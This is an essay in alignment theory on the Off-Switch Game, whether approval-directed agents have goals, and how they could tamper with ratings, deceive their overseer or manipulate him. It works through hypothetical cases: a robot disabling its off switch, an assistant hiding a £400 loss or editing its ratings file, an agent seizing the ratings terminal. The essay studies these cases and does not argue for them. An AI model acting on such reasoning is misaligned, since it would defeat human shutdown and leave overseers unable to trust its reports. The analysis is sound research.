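Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made this reasoning precise in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to a human, and it wants *U* to be high but doesn't know what it is. It can take the action immediately, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling the human what it proposes and waiting while she either presses the switch or lets it go ahead.

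Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options have these expected values:

- **Acting:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Deferring to a perfectly rational human:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot defers and gains 4 by doing so, which is the expected loss that the human prevents by pressing the switch when the action is bad. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

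Real humans make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4*e* × (−10), or 6 − 10*e*. This is more than the 2 the robot gets by disabling the switch only if *e* is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

We can repeat the calculation for a robot that thinks the action is good with probability *p*. Acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so deferring is better when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. A robot inclined to act will therefore defer only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

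| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring beats acting if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never |

A robot that is certain about *U* has nothing to learn from the human. It is indifferent between acting and deferring if she never makes mistakes, and it bypasses her if she might. Sometimes we would want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't show the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly 99% sure that it is right will also bypass a competent adult who makes a mistake one time in fifty.

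The paper models errors more realistically by letting the human make more mistakes when less is at stake, which can lead the robot to consult her only on important matters. She lets an action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how irrational she is. If β is 10, she errs about 27% of the time when the stakes are ±10, so the robot in the original example defers to her. When the stakes are ±1, she errs about 48% of the time, and a robot with the same probabilities acts without consulting her.

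For a robot whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives a formula for Δ, the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. The other term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the strength of the connection between the human's choices and *U*. If either disappears, the robot no longer has a positive reason to defer.

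This robot maximises expected utility at every step, including when it lets the human switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to get this behaviour by adding something to a given utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that approach achieved was to make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell's robot prefers to leave the switch working, because it is uncertain about *U* and treats the human's choice as evidence about it. So Shah was right that an agent with a goal taken from someone else can lack the usual incentive to survive, but an agent without that incentive can still be goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

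Later work has relaxed some of the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let a human of limited rationality send the AI system messages about her preferences. They again found that the system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

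If the robot defers because it is uncertain, we would expect it to defer less as it learns. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot serving a population of customers and found that it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also warn that in their game the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

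A robot will also defer if the human minds being bypassed enough. Suppose the robot is certain that an action is worth 10, and the human errs 5% of the time. Deferring is then worth 9.5, so the robot acts. But if the human's dislike of being bypassed subtracts more than 0.5 from the value of acting, the robot defers, even though it is certain about everything she wants. This is close to Christiano's explanation of why act-based agents let their overseers switch them off. The protection depends on what the human wants, so a human who didn't mind being bypassed would lose it.

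### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea (2021) argue in *An externalist teleology* that all goal-directed things are guided from outside. Young sunflowers turn to follow the sun. They need genes and internal mechanisms to do it, but these don't determine which way the plant turns, and sunflowers in a greenhouse with a fixed light stop moving from east to west. The sound of a target ship guides a homing torpedo, which returns to its course if a current drags it away (persistence) and can find the ship from many starting points (plasticity). Babcock and McShea take these two features as the hallmarks of goal-directedness.

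The torpedo turns when the ship turns. Its heading depends entirely on the decisions of the ship's captain, but it is still directed at the ship. Shah's assistant changes from X to Y in much the same way.

Babcock and McShea also discuss an organism that moves towards light in one phase of its life and away from it in another, because a gene switches. They think this probably involves two goal-directed systems, rather than a gene directing the movement from inside. Light guides the organism's movement in both phases, and something larger than the gene guides the switch. We could likewise say that Hugh's reasons for giving up X belong to one system and his assistant's pursuit of what he wants belongs to another.

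They also apply their account to people. In their view, an intention to buy bread surrounds a person's conscious thoughts and keeps nudging them back towards bread. This is speculative, and they acknowledge that neuroscientists know little about how intentions drive thought and action. But if it's right, anyone who excludes Arthur because its guidance comes from outside must also exclude Hugh. In a later paper, *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea present outside guidance as working alongside internal mechanisms.

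We don't have to accept their theory to count Arthur as goal-directed. Okasha describes the opposing view of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who thought a goal-directed process follows an internal program that encodes the goal. Mayr was thinking of programs that evolved, but if we extend his view to programs that people write, "take the action that Hugh would rate highest" looks like a reasonable candidate for such a program.

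A related debate concerns intentionality, the philosopher's term for being about something. An encyclopedia is about the world only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived from theirs. Many philosophers have thought that human minds have original intentionality, which doesn't come from anyone else. Daniel Dennett rejected this distinction, and one of his thought experiments is useful here.

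Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate until 2401 inside a large robot whose only purpose is to protect you. Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans, find energy, avoid danger and compete or cooperate with other robots. Some philosophers would say that its goals and thoughts are derived from yours. Dennett replied that human beings are in the same position, because natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett fails to show that human thoughts lack original intentionality.

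Whoever is right, the robot will look for energy and defend itself for four hundred years. Its goal came from you, but you are asleep and can't tell it anything, so it acts like an agent with a goal of its own.

### Which agents fall on each side

Whether an agent is goal-directed therefore can't depend on where its goal came from. Shah remarked in another exchange that even a goal-directed agent has to get its goal from somewhere, which means from humans. (A reader objected that the goal might come from idealised humans or an explicit list of values, but people would have to write the list.) Hugh gave the cost-minimising agent its goal when he set it up. The distinction depends on whether the agent's aim continues to follow the person's wishes afterwards.

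| Agent | Does its aim follow the person's later wishes? | Will it let the person switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-minimising agent | No | Not if this would stop it from booking the trip cheaply |
| Robot guarding a sleeping owner | No | The owner can't ask |
| Imitator, after training stops | Usually not | Only if it predicts that the person would accept this in its place |
| Robot in the Off-Switch Game | Yes, as far as it can learn them | If it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is |
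| Arthur | Yes | If it predicts that Hugh would approve |
| Agent that does what is good for Hugh | Only where his wishes affect his good | If it thinks this is good for him |

This distinction is principled, because we can state it without mentioning approval and apply it sensibly to robots and imitators as well as to Arthur. The complaint that Shah had merely patched a definition therefore doesn't apply to it. The distinction also matters for safety, because an agent whose aim follows Hugh's wishes is less prone to the lock-in that worried Christiano.

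But every agent in the table has a goal, and the line only separates two kinds of goal. An agent on Arthur's side of the line isn't necessarily safe, either. Shah accepted that a system which learns what people want from their behaviour could misinterpret it, end up with some other goal and cause a catastrophe. He also imagined an agent that takes a new instruction from a human every morning and plans only until the evening, and he thought that very powerful optimisation over a single day was probably unsafe. And an agent that serves someone who wants power in effect pursues power too. A dictator's assistant will help him seize property and stay in office, even if it always lets him switch it off.

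## Can the line be drawn between ranking actions and ranking outcomes?

The cost-minimising agent scores the results of buying each ticket, whereas Arthur scores the act of buying it. Perhaps an agent has a goal only if it ranks states of the world. Arthur would then have no goal, however faithfully it follows Hugh, because it ranks acts by approval.

The line is hard to draw because a score for actions is easy to rewrite as a score for outcomes. Shah showed that any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function over entire histories of the world.

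### Every agent maximises something

Shah was answering an argument about very capable AI systems. It starts from the fact that inconsistent preferences can cost money. Suppose Hugh has a ticket for an evening flight. He would pay a penny to swap it for a morning flight, another penny to swap the morning flight for an afternoon one, and a third to swap the afternoon flight for the evening one. An airline could sell him all three swaps, leaving him with his original ticket and three pennies fewer. A very intelligent agent would presumably notice this and stop. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Many people think such maximisers are dangerous, so it can seem to follow that any sufficiently intelligent agent is dangerous.

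Shah replied that the step about utility functions is empty, because every agent maximises one. Take any agent, and let *h* be the history so far and *a* an action. Now define:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would in fact take *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximises U. We can do the same with complete histories, giving 1 to the history that occurs and 0 to all others. Grace (2021) restates the argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that rewards exactly that. Even Hugh's circular swaps maximise some utility function, because a history in which he pays three pennies and gets his ticket back differs from one in which he never trades, and the theorem allows him to prefer the first.

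One of the researchers who had published the construction earlier told Shah that the agent should score 0 forever once it departs from its usual behaviour. This correction isn't needed if the agent runs forever, as Shah had been assuming, but it matters if the agent can wear out. Suppose a robot twitches every minute and will wear out after ten minutes, but would last for a hundred if it spent the first minute oiling itself. At one point per twitch, twitching throughout earns 10 points and oiling first earns 99, so a robot that just twitches isn't maximising its points. If it scores 0 forever after a single departure, oiling first earns nothing, and the robot that just twitches is a perfect maximiser. A robot would therefore have a reason to look after itself if it maximised its total number of twitches, but not if it merely twitched.

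People disagree about how much of the original argument this leaves intact. Grace thinks that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step, arguing that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a strategy that another available strategy beats. Yudkowsky objects that training which grades later outcomes will weed out agents that run in circles, whatever strange preferences they might have in principle. He may well be right, but then the training, not consistency alone, makes outcomes matter to the agent. Shah accepts arguments of this kind and wanted people to state the extra premise.

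Arthur maximises a utility function, but so does the twitching creature. Whether Arthur has a goal therefore depends on which utility functions count as goals.

### Which utility functions count

We could allow only utility functions that rank snapshots, meaning states of the world at a single time. This excludes Arthur. Suppose Arthur needs Hugh's passport number for a booking and can either copy it from a form Hugh sent or find it by reading Hugh's private letters, which would leave no trace. Both actions lead to the same booking, so an agent that ranks snapshots has to be indifferent between them. Arthur isn't, because Hugh would rate reading the letters much lower.

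But the restriction also excludes ordinary human goals. A mountaineer who wants to climb Everest won't be satisfied if a helicopter puts her on the summit, even if the view is identical. Shah notes that snapshots can't capture everything we care about. If we allow utility functions over whole histories, the definition includes the mountaineer again, but it also includes Arthur and the twitching creature.

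Shah suggests an intermediate restriction, to agents that explicitly represent a utility function and maximise its expected value. He would expect such agents to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be relatively simple for an agent to represent it explicitly, and simple functions are particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. "Whatever Hugh would rate highest" is a short rule, and Arthur explicitly calculates the ratings, so Arthur seems to qualify. One could object that the rule is short only because it refers to Hugh, and that writing out all his judgements would take volumes, but the same objection applies to human well-being, which Shah wanted to count as a goal.

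Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, applies the simplicity requirement to our predictions instead of the utility function. He proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility. The best way can be the one that takes the least computation, as when we predict a chess program by asking what we would do to win instead of working through its code by hand. It can also be the shortest program that makes the prediction. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly, or one that models the whole world and picks whatever leads to the robot's actual future. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed. The choice of programming language changes these lengths only by a fixed amount.

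Arthur is an unusual case for Fernandez because describing how it works mechanically already means describing a maximiser. The shortest program that predicts Arthur probably estimates Hugh's rating of each action and picks the action with the highest. This models Arthur as a maximiser of *utility* only if a rating of an action can be a utility, which is the question we started with. Fernandez adds that the details of the formalism may not matter much. It may be enough to model a system as having something like preferences and a reasonably accurate picture of the world, and Arthur is goal-directed by that looser standard.

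Shah objected that many people can best predict their laptops by treating them as pursuing goals, yet don't need to worry that the laptops will take over the world. Another reader replied that the definition should cover mice too, and that a system gets more dangerous as our best model of it becomes a more powerful optimiser. A further objection was that the test has little practical use. To find out whether a maximiser is the best model of a proposed AI system, we have to work out how the system behaves, and by then we could probably tell directly whether it will deceive us.

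Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, requires that the agent express its goals in its own concepts. This rules out the history that gets a 1 in Shah's construction, since no agent has a concept that picks out one complete history of the universe. Approval can still qualify, because Arthur must have some concept of Hugh's approval to predict it, and that concept groups together a vast number of situations that differ in other ways. When a reader suggested that these goals were really utility functions over such groups of situations, Ngo liked the idea of grouping but said that his definition also includes deontological goals such as not lying, which concern the agent's conduct rather than its results. He therefore rejects the line between acts and outcomes as a test for goals.

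Steven Byrnes comes closest to drawing that line in *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, which separates preferences about future states of the world from other preferences, such as a preference about what one is doing now. Approval seems to belong in the second group, unless Hugh judges actions by the future states they lead to.

A commenter on Shah's argument illustrated these other preferences with a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they finish with, but they enjoy making share prices briefly match their favourite numbers, so they pass up easy profits. Someone replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving most of the trading to players with consistent strategies. So even if some agents can rank actions and others outcomes, competition may favour those that rank outcomes.

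| What counts as a goal | Does "what Hugh would approve of" count? |
|---|---|
| Any ranking of snapshots | No, because Hugh can rate two routes to the same snapshot differently |
| Any ranking of histories | Yes, but so does everything else |
| A simple, explicit utility function | Yes, if the rule may refer to Hugh |
| Whatever best predicts the agent (Fernandez) | Probably |
| A ranking in the agent's own concepts (Ngo) | Yes |
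| A preference about future states (Byrnes) | Only if Hugh's ratings depend on future states |

The restrictions that exclude approval as a goal are the ones that require goals to be about states of the world. This requirement is at least a general rule, and it has independent support, because agents usually want power in order to bring about some future state.

### How outcomes return through the ratings

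The exclusion depends on whether Hugh rates acts or their consequences. In Arbital's example, where the bridge has a 1% chance of collapse, Arthur drove across when Hugh gave 1 to the best act and 0 to the other. Hugh could instead rate consequences, giving 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to waiting, which only delays Arthur a little.

| How Hugh rates | Crossing, if the bridge holds | Crossing, if it collapses | Waiting, if it would hold | Waiting, if it would collapse | Expected rating of crossing | Expected rating of waiting |
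|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best act 1, other act 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| By consequences | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

When Hugh rates by consequences, Arthur waits, and would cross only if the chance of collapse were below 0.5%. Under the other scheme, Arthur would cross even if the chance were 49%, because crossing would still be more likely than waiting to be the best act.

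But the safer scheme makes Arthur's calculation the same as a goal-directed agent's. Write *s* for the facts Arthur is unsure about, which here means whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh's rating of *a* is the utility of the result that *a* would have given *s*, then:

E[V(*a*)] = Σ P(*s*) × U(result of *a* given *s*)

The right-hand side is the usual expected utility formula with Hugh's utility function. An agent whose goal was to get across safely and on time, and who assigned the same utilities to the outcomes, would make the same choice for the same reason.

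Christiano's other fix was to judge Arthur by the evidence it had. Here Hugh would give 1 to waiting and 0 to crossing, whether or not the bridge will collapse. Arthur's sum then no longer includes the chance of a collapse, but Hugh has to compare 0.99 with 0.995 himself to decide that waiting was best. We could tell that Arthur ranks actions by inspecting its code, but not by watching the car.

Arthur and the goal-directed agent can still choose different actions when Hugh knows less than Arthur does. Suppose Hugh rates each action by the utility he expects from it. If he has at least all of Arthur's evidence, and both reason correctly from the same starting assumptions, the rating Arthur expects from Hugh equals the utility Arthur expects from the action. If Hugh lacks some of the evidence, or can't understand it, the two can differ. For example, Arthur might detect a vibration and be able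 to tell that a bridge cable is about to snap, but have no explanation that would convince Hugh. Hugh would rate crossing highly, so Arthur would cross, while an agent that ranked outcomes by the same utilities would wait.

The line between acts and outcomes therefore matters in practice where Hugh's understanding is incomplete. It will sometimes protect him, because Arthur won't carry out a brilliant scheme that Hugh would find baffling, but in the bridge example it gets him killed.

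Hugh doesn't have to rate actions by their consequences. He could give 0 to every false declaration, however much money it would save. Whether Arthur is in effect ranking outcomes therefore depends partly on how Hugh rates, and Christiano told Hugh to rate by expected consequences. Christiano also says that the rules of thumb for goal-directed and approval-directed behaviour will coincide in many cases, perhaps most. For example, when he decides what a piece of code should do next, he very often asks what end result he wants.

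More recent designs also base approval of an action on its expected results. In a 2025 interview with Filan about a training method called MONA, David Lindner described an approval reward that mostly evaluates the long-term impact of an intermediate action.

### The size of an action

Arthur takes the highest-rated action on a list of those available, so a lot depends on what the list contains. An action can be as small as pressing one key or as large as running the company this year.

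Suppose Arthur is writing a message of 1,000 characters on a keyboard with 50 keys. If each keystroke is an action, Arthur compares 50 ratings at a time, or 50,000 in all. If the whole message is one action, there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, a number with about 1,700 digits. Some of them may be extremely persuasive, or may get a high rating only because Hugh misunderstands them. A powerful search over complete messages is much more likely to find one of these than choosing one keystroke at a time. If one action is a year of running a company, there are even more options. A plan for the year can cover every contingency, so Arthur can do as much planning as any goal-directed agent while still "ranking actions".

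Smaller actions leave Arthur less room to plan, but they also make it harder for Hugh to avoid thinking about outcomes. Typing the letter *t* is neither good nor bad in itself, so Hugh can rate it only by where it leads, which requires some idea of how the message should continue. When the actions are keystrokes, Hugh ends up doing most of the planning. If the action is a year-long plan, Hugh can judge the conduct of the whole plan, such as whether it is honest, but Arthur has much more freedom to find one that exploits Hugh's mistakes.

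A reader worried that Arthur might seize the terminal through which Hugh enters his ratings. Christiano replied that designers could guard against this by making each action too small to contain an entire plan for seizing control. If Hugh had to evaluate whole plans, the problem would come back, but it would be easier to handle because people could watch the plan unfold and take other precautions.

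The reader also pointed out that it isn't obvious what counts as a single step. One action might immediately cut the connection to the terminal and then take as long as necessary to gain control of it. Pressing Enter is a single keystroke, but it can start a program that runs the company for a year. The relevant measure of an action's size is how much can happen before Hugh's next rating has any effect, which may have little to do with how small the action looks on the list.

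### Carlsmith's case for judging actions

In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, recently argued for making AI systems that judge actions. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods will produce AI systems with strange, inhuman motives, and that such systems will be catastrophic if they are powerful enough.

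Carlsmith accepts that a system could be disastrous if it optimised very hard for long-term outcomes that were slightly wrong. But he doesn't think we need to build systems whose long-term aims we would be happy to see pursued that hard. He wants AI systems that follow instructions safely, and the most important motives for this are those that lead a system to reject options such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. These motives apply mainly to actions. He thinks they can be rather alien as long as they produce safe behaviour in the situations the system actually meets.

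An agent with such a motive checks whether an action involves lying and, if so, refuses. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells, so it may refuse to lie today even if refusing will predictably cause it to tell five lies later. Similarly, Carlsmith's ideal instruction-follower checks whether an action follows its instructions, and isn't trying to follow as many instructions as possible over time.

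The difference shows up if somebody tells the agent to shut down. Suppose it expects 364 more instructions if it stays on. An agent that maximises the number of instructions it follows gets 1 for shutting down and 364 for refusing, so it refuses. Carlsmith's agent shuts down, because only shutting down follows the instruction.

We can still write down a utility function for Carlsmith's agent at any given moment. He suggests one that gives great weight to the agent not lying at time *t*, but we would have to replace it at the next moment with one about not lying then. If we use a single fixed function instead, such as minimising lies, we will make bad predictions. This is a better reason than Shah's construction provides to distinguish judging actions from pursuing a goal.

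However, Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AI systems to bring about results over years. When such a system follows an instruction, he says, pursuing the result is what following the instruction consists of. The system neither values the result for its own sake nor pursues it as a means to something further. He compares it to a virtuous person who works hard to save children's lives because that is what being virtuous involves. Arthur would pursue profits in the same way if Hugh approved of its doing so.

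An agent that pursues money but won't break the law has a reason to look for gaps in the law. An agent that won't lie may find a way to take control without lying. Alignment researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. Carlsmith thinks it is worst when a system has many easy routes to power, so he also wants to restrict what the system can do. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down power.

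For some systems, his case might need only a limit on time horizon, not a line between acts and outcomes. Carlsmith explains that power is usually worth seeking only for an agent that wants to cause particular consequences and has time to use it. A system that cares about outcomes only over a short period therefore has less reason to seek power, and he thinks fairly myopic systems could still do valuable work, such as monitoring other AI systems or helping with alignment research. Shah was less confident about short horizons for very powerful systems. The limit would also have to apply to Hugh's ratings. Arthur gives no weight to later scores, but if Hugh looks twenty years ahead when he rates, Arthur's choices will serve twenty-year aims.

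A system that has to pursue results over years can't be given a time limit, and Carlsmith does need some of the system's motives to concern actions. The system must reject some actions because of what they are, even when the results look good. If it ranked actions by their long-term results, it would again have a motive to seek power. The distinction between rejecting actions for what they are and ranking them by their results is narrower than the one between approval and goals, and an agent that rejects some actions this way can still pursue goals in every ordinary sense.

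Arthur could be on either side of the line, depending on how Hugh rates plans. Suppose Arthur is choosing between an honest plan for the company that would make £10 million and a dishonest one that would make £12 million. If Hugh treats dishonesty as equivalent to losing £3 million, Arthur will choose the honest plan, but it would choose a dishonest one that made £14 million. If Hugh gives 0 to any plan that involves deceiving people, no amount of profit will change the result. Hugh also has an advantage over someone who lists forbidden actions in advance, because he can reject a plan that misleads customers without containing a false statement. But he has to notice the deception, which is harder when the action he is rating lasts a year.

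## Does the agent try to win approval, or only use approval to choose?

Hugh can reject a dishonest plan only if he notices the dishonesty, so it matters whether Arthur has a reason to hide it. That depends on how Arthur uses approval, which isn't clear from the name "approval-directed". An agent might treat approval as a future outcome that it tries to bring about, or as a present standard that it applies to its plans and doesn't try to alter.

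Suppose Hugh asks Arthur for a report on last year's travel, and Arthur had lost £400 by missing a refund deadline. Arthur can admit the loss in the report, conceal it, or break into the file that holds Hugh's ratings and give itself a perfect score. Each action has three ratings: the number that ends up in the file, Hugh's sincere opinion a month later, and the rating Hugh would give now if he understood what Arthur was about to do and thought it over.

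| Action | Rating in the file | Hugh's sincere later rating | Hugh's present considered rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Deceptive report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Altering the file | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Hugh never finds out about the £400, so he goes on thinking well of the deceptive report. He does find out about the file.

An agent that maximises the number in the file will alter it. An agent that maximises Hugh's later opinion will write the deceptive report, and one that applies Hugh's present judgement will report honestly. The term "approval-directed" could reasonably describe any of these agents, but only the honest one follows the rule Christiano gave for Arthur.

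Hugh's present considered rating differs from his later one partly in what he knows. If Arthur predicted only the rating Hugh would give today after a quick look at the deceptive report, he would predict 0.9 and deceive Hugh. Timing also matters. Suppose Arthur could spend a month persuading Hugh that a good assistant doesn't tell a busy employer about small losses. By the end, Hugh would know about the £400 and rate the whole campaign 0.95, but he would rate it 0.1 if we described it to him today. An agent that maximised Hugh's fully informed later opinion would run the campaign.

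### Demski's parallel

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) connects this problem to an older one about utility functions. It starts with agents that predict their reward and act to maximize it. Such an agent has a reason to wirehead, meaning to take over whatever supplies the reward.

An *observation-utility agent* avoids this by judging its plans with the utility function it has now. Suppose an agent's utility function counts the errors the agent has corrected in Hugh's accounts. The agent can correct 40 errors, or it can edit the function to return 1,000 whatever happens. If it chooses by predicting what the function will return, it will edit the function, because 1,000 is more than 40. An observation-utility agent applies its present function to each plan instead. Editing scores 0 because it corrects no errors, and correcting the errors scores 40, so the agent corrects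 them.

Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the function is supposed to measure how much a human likes a plan, because the agent can then manipulate the human instead of tampering with the function. Approval-directed agents are Demski's answer to the hard problem, because they make the human part of the process that selects actions.

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, spells out the parallel. If the current human judges the plans, then a plan to brainwash him will generally get a low score, because the person judging it is the one who hasn't been brainwashed. We can write H(*a*) for the rating that Hugh as he is now would give to action *a*, and Hₐ(*a*) for the rating he would give after *a* had affected him:

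- **Approval as an outcome:** choose the action with the highest Hₐ(*a*).
- **Approval as a standard:** choose the action with the highest H(*a*).

The agent that alters the file fails at the easy problem. The agent that writes the deceptive report leaves the file alone, so it copes with the easy problem and fails at the hard one. (Demski counts assistance games, such as the Off-Switch Game, as observation-utility designs, and warns that the human in them may still be open to manipulation, depending on the setup.)

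This distinction has an advantage over a list of forbidden tricks. Demski imagines training a system to build bridges by rewarding it when its camera shows a finished bridge. The system could put a video of a bridge in front of the camera. Its designers could punish that trick and then the next, but they would have to think of every trick in advance, and the system keeps learning while the test stays the same. Changing what judges the plans can remove the motive for a whole family of tricks at once. Demski adds that designers then tend to make new patches at a higher level.

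The distinction also isn't ad hoc, since we can state it without mentioning approval and apply it to the agent that corrects accounts. But that agent clearly has a goal, and the distinction groups it with Arthur.

### A stand-in for Hugh

Demski mainly questioned whether we can trust an approval-directed agent's learned model of human evaluation, and whether such an agent could compete with systems that plan ahead.

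The learned model is necessary because Hugh can't do the judging himself. Byrnes points out that a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, which makes millions a year, and that a useful AI system would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be in the system's own internal terms, which Hugh might be unable to read. So the system needs a substitute for Hugh, and the substitute may come apart from the real one. (A powerful search for high ratings makes any such errors worse.)

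The table shows another way the substitute can go wrong. An honest report scores 0.8 in every column. If Arthur learns about approval only from honest reports, its evidence fits "the number in the file", "what Hugh will think later" and "what Hugh would think now" equally well, no matter how many reports it sees.

Demski found much the same problem in teaching a system to build bridges. Suppose the system learns a physical model of the world and a separate rule for which situations count as bridge-building. People have to label the examples, so the rule "situations that people labelled as bridge-building" always fits the examples at least as well as the intended rule. Designers can't correct this with more labels, because any new label fits that rule too. Demski tentatively suggested having people classify made-up examples, including imaginary worlds in which nobody is evaluating anything.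 For Arthur, this would mean asking Hugh to rate a deceptive report that nobody has sent him, with the deception pointed out. That would distinguish the last column from the others, but only if someone has thought of the relevant kind of deception.

Byrnes restates the difficulty about competition as a limit on what Hugh knows. If approval is an outcome the agent pursues, it can please Hugh using ideas he has never heard of, but if approval is the standard it uses to choose, it must consult a model of Hugh as it deliberates, and that model has to judge ideas Hugh couldn't understand. Byrnes gives the example of a system that is inventing nanotechnology and has to decide whether to explore some exotic kind of resonance. Hugh's judgement is no help because he doesn't currently know what the words mean.

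Christiano's answer was to give Hugh assistants and time to reflect. A commenter under Byrnes's post suggested rewarding the system for explanations that the simulated human can follow well enough to rerun the experiments. They reasoned that the system didn't start with the exotic concept either, so it must have built it from concepts closer to what people understand, unless the concept is nonsense and the human ought to reject it. This might work for some concepts, but Hugh may not have time to follow a long chain of steps, even if he can understand each one.

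Explanations can also influence Hugh's judgement. In his Arbital essay on abstract approval-direction, Christiano accepts that some incentive to manipulate remains if real people supply the ratings. The agent gains nothing by manipulating people when it carries out an action, but it may gain by choosing actions whose descriptions distort the reader's judgement. He notes that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker. A commenter on a later version of his proposal imagined a simulated Hugh reading descriptions of actions until one of them brainwashed him. Somebody replied that the chosen actions would do their harm when described to Hugh, not when executed. That is only partly reassuring, since an action chosen because its description hypnotised Hugh could be almost anything.

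### Actions that change the ratings

Demski described approval-directed agents as maximising approval of individual actions, instead of planning to maximise approval overall. This short-sightedness itself gives some protection. In his interview with Filan, Lindner explained how it works in the training method MONA. Tampering with a reward usually requires an agent to do something odd now so that it can collect high rewards later. Suppose an honest agent would earn 0.8 at each of ten steps, for a total of 8. An agent that spends the first step preparing to tamper earns 0.2 for that step and 1.0 for each of the other nine, for a total of 9.2. Training on the total therefore favours tampering. MONA reinforces the first step only by the approval it gets at the time, so it favours the honest action, which earns 0.8 instead of 0.2. This works even if the overseer doesn't understand the scheme,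 as long as the preparatory step doesn't look especially good.

But a short-sighted agent can still try to win approval instead of only using it to choose. The reader who worried about the ratings terminal told Christiano that when Arthur learns from examples, it closely resembles a version of AIXI (a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent) that looks only one step ahead. Such an agent would still take over if it could do so in a single step. The reader also imagined an argument that would hack Hugh's mind, giving him alien values and a high opinion of Arthur, and expected Arthur to show it to Hugh.

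Christiano replied that Arthur's action can affect its rating in two ways. It determines which action Hugh is rating, and it can change how Hugh rates every action. One-step AIXI considers both effects when choosing an action, while Arthur considers only the first. Christiano illustrated this with an action X that causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, and an action Y that Hugh always rates 0.1 higher than X.

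Suppose X is booking Hugh's flight and sending him a flattering note, and Y is just booking the flight. The note puts Hugh in a generous mood, although in any mood he thinks such notes are a slight waste of time. If he would normally rate X at 0.5, the ratings are as follows:

| What the agent does | Hugh's rating of X | Hugh's rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that wants to receive approval compares the 0.7 it would get for X with the 0.6 it would get for Y, so it chooses X and sends the note. Arthur compares the two ratings within a row. Y is rated 0.1 higher in both rows, so Arthur books the flight without the note, even if it doesn't know which row it will end up in.

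This gives us a behavioural test, which the distinction between acts and outcomes often didn't. Let *b* be the amount by which X raises every rating and *m* the margin by which Hugh prefers Y. An agent that seeks approval takes X whenever *b* is greater than *m*, while Arthur takes Y however large *b* is. We could vary *b* and see whether the agent's choice changes.

Neither result of the test is conclusive. An approval-seeking agent that doesn't know about Hugh's moods will take Y, and so will one that suspects a test and expects to do better later by looking scrupulous. An agent that used Hugh's judgement as a standard might take X if it was wrong about his taste in notes. It would be more informative if the agent stopped sending notes once they no longer affected Hugh's mood.

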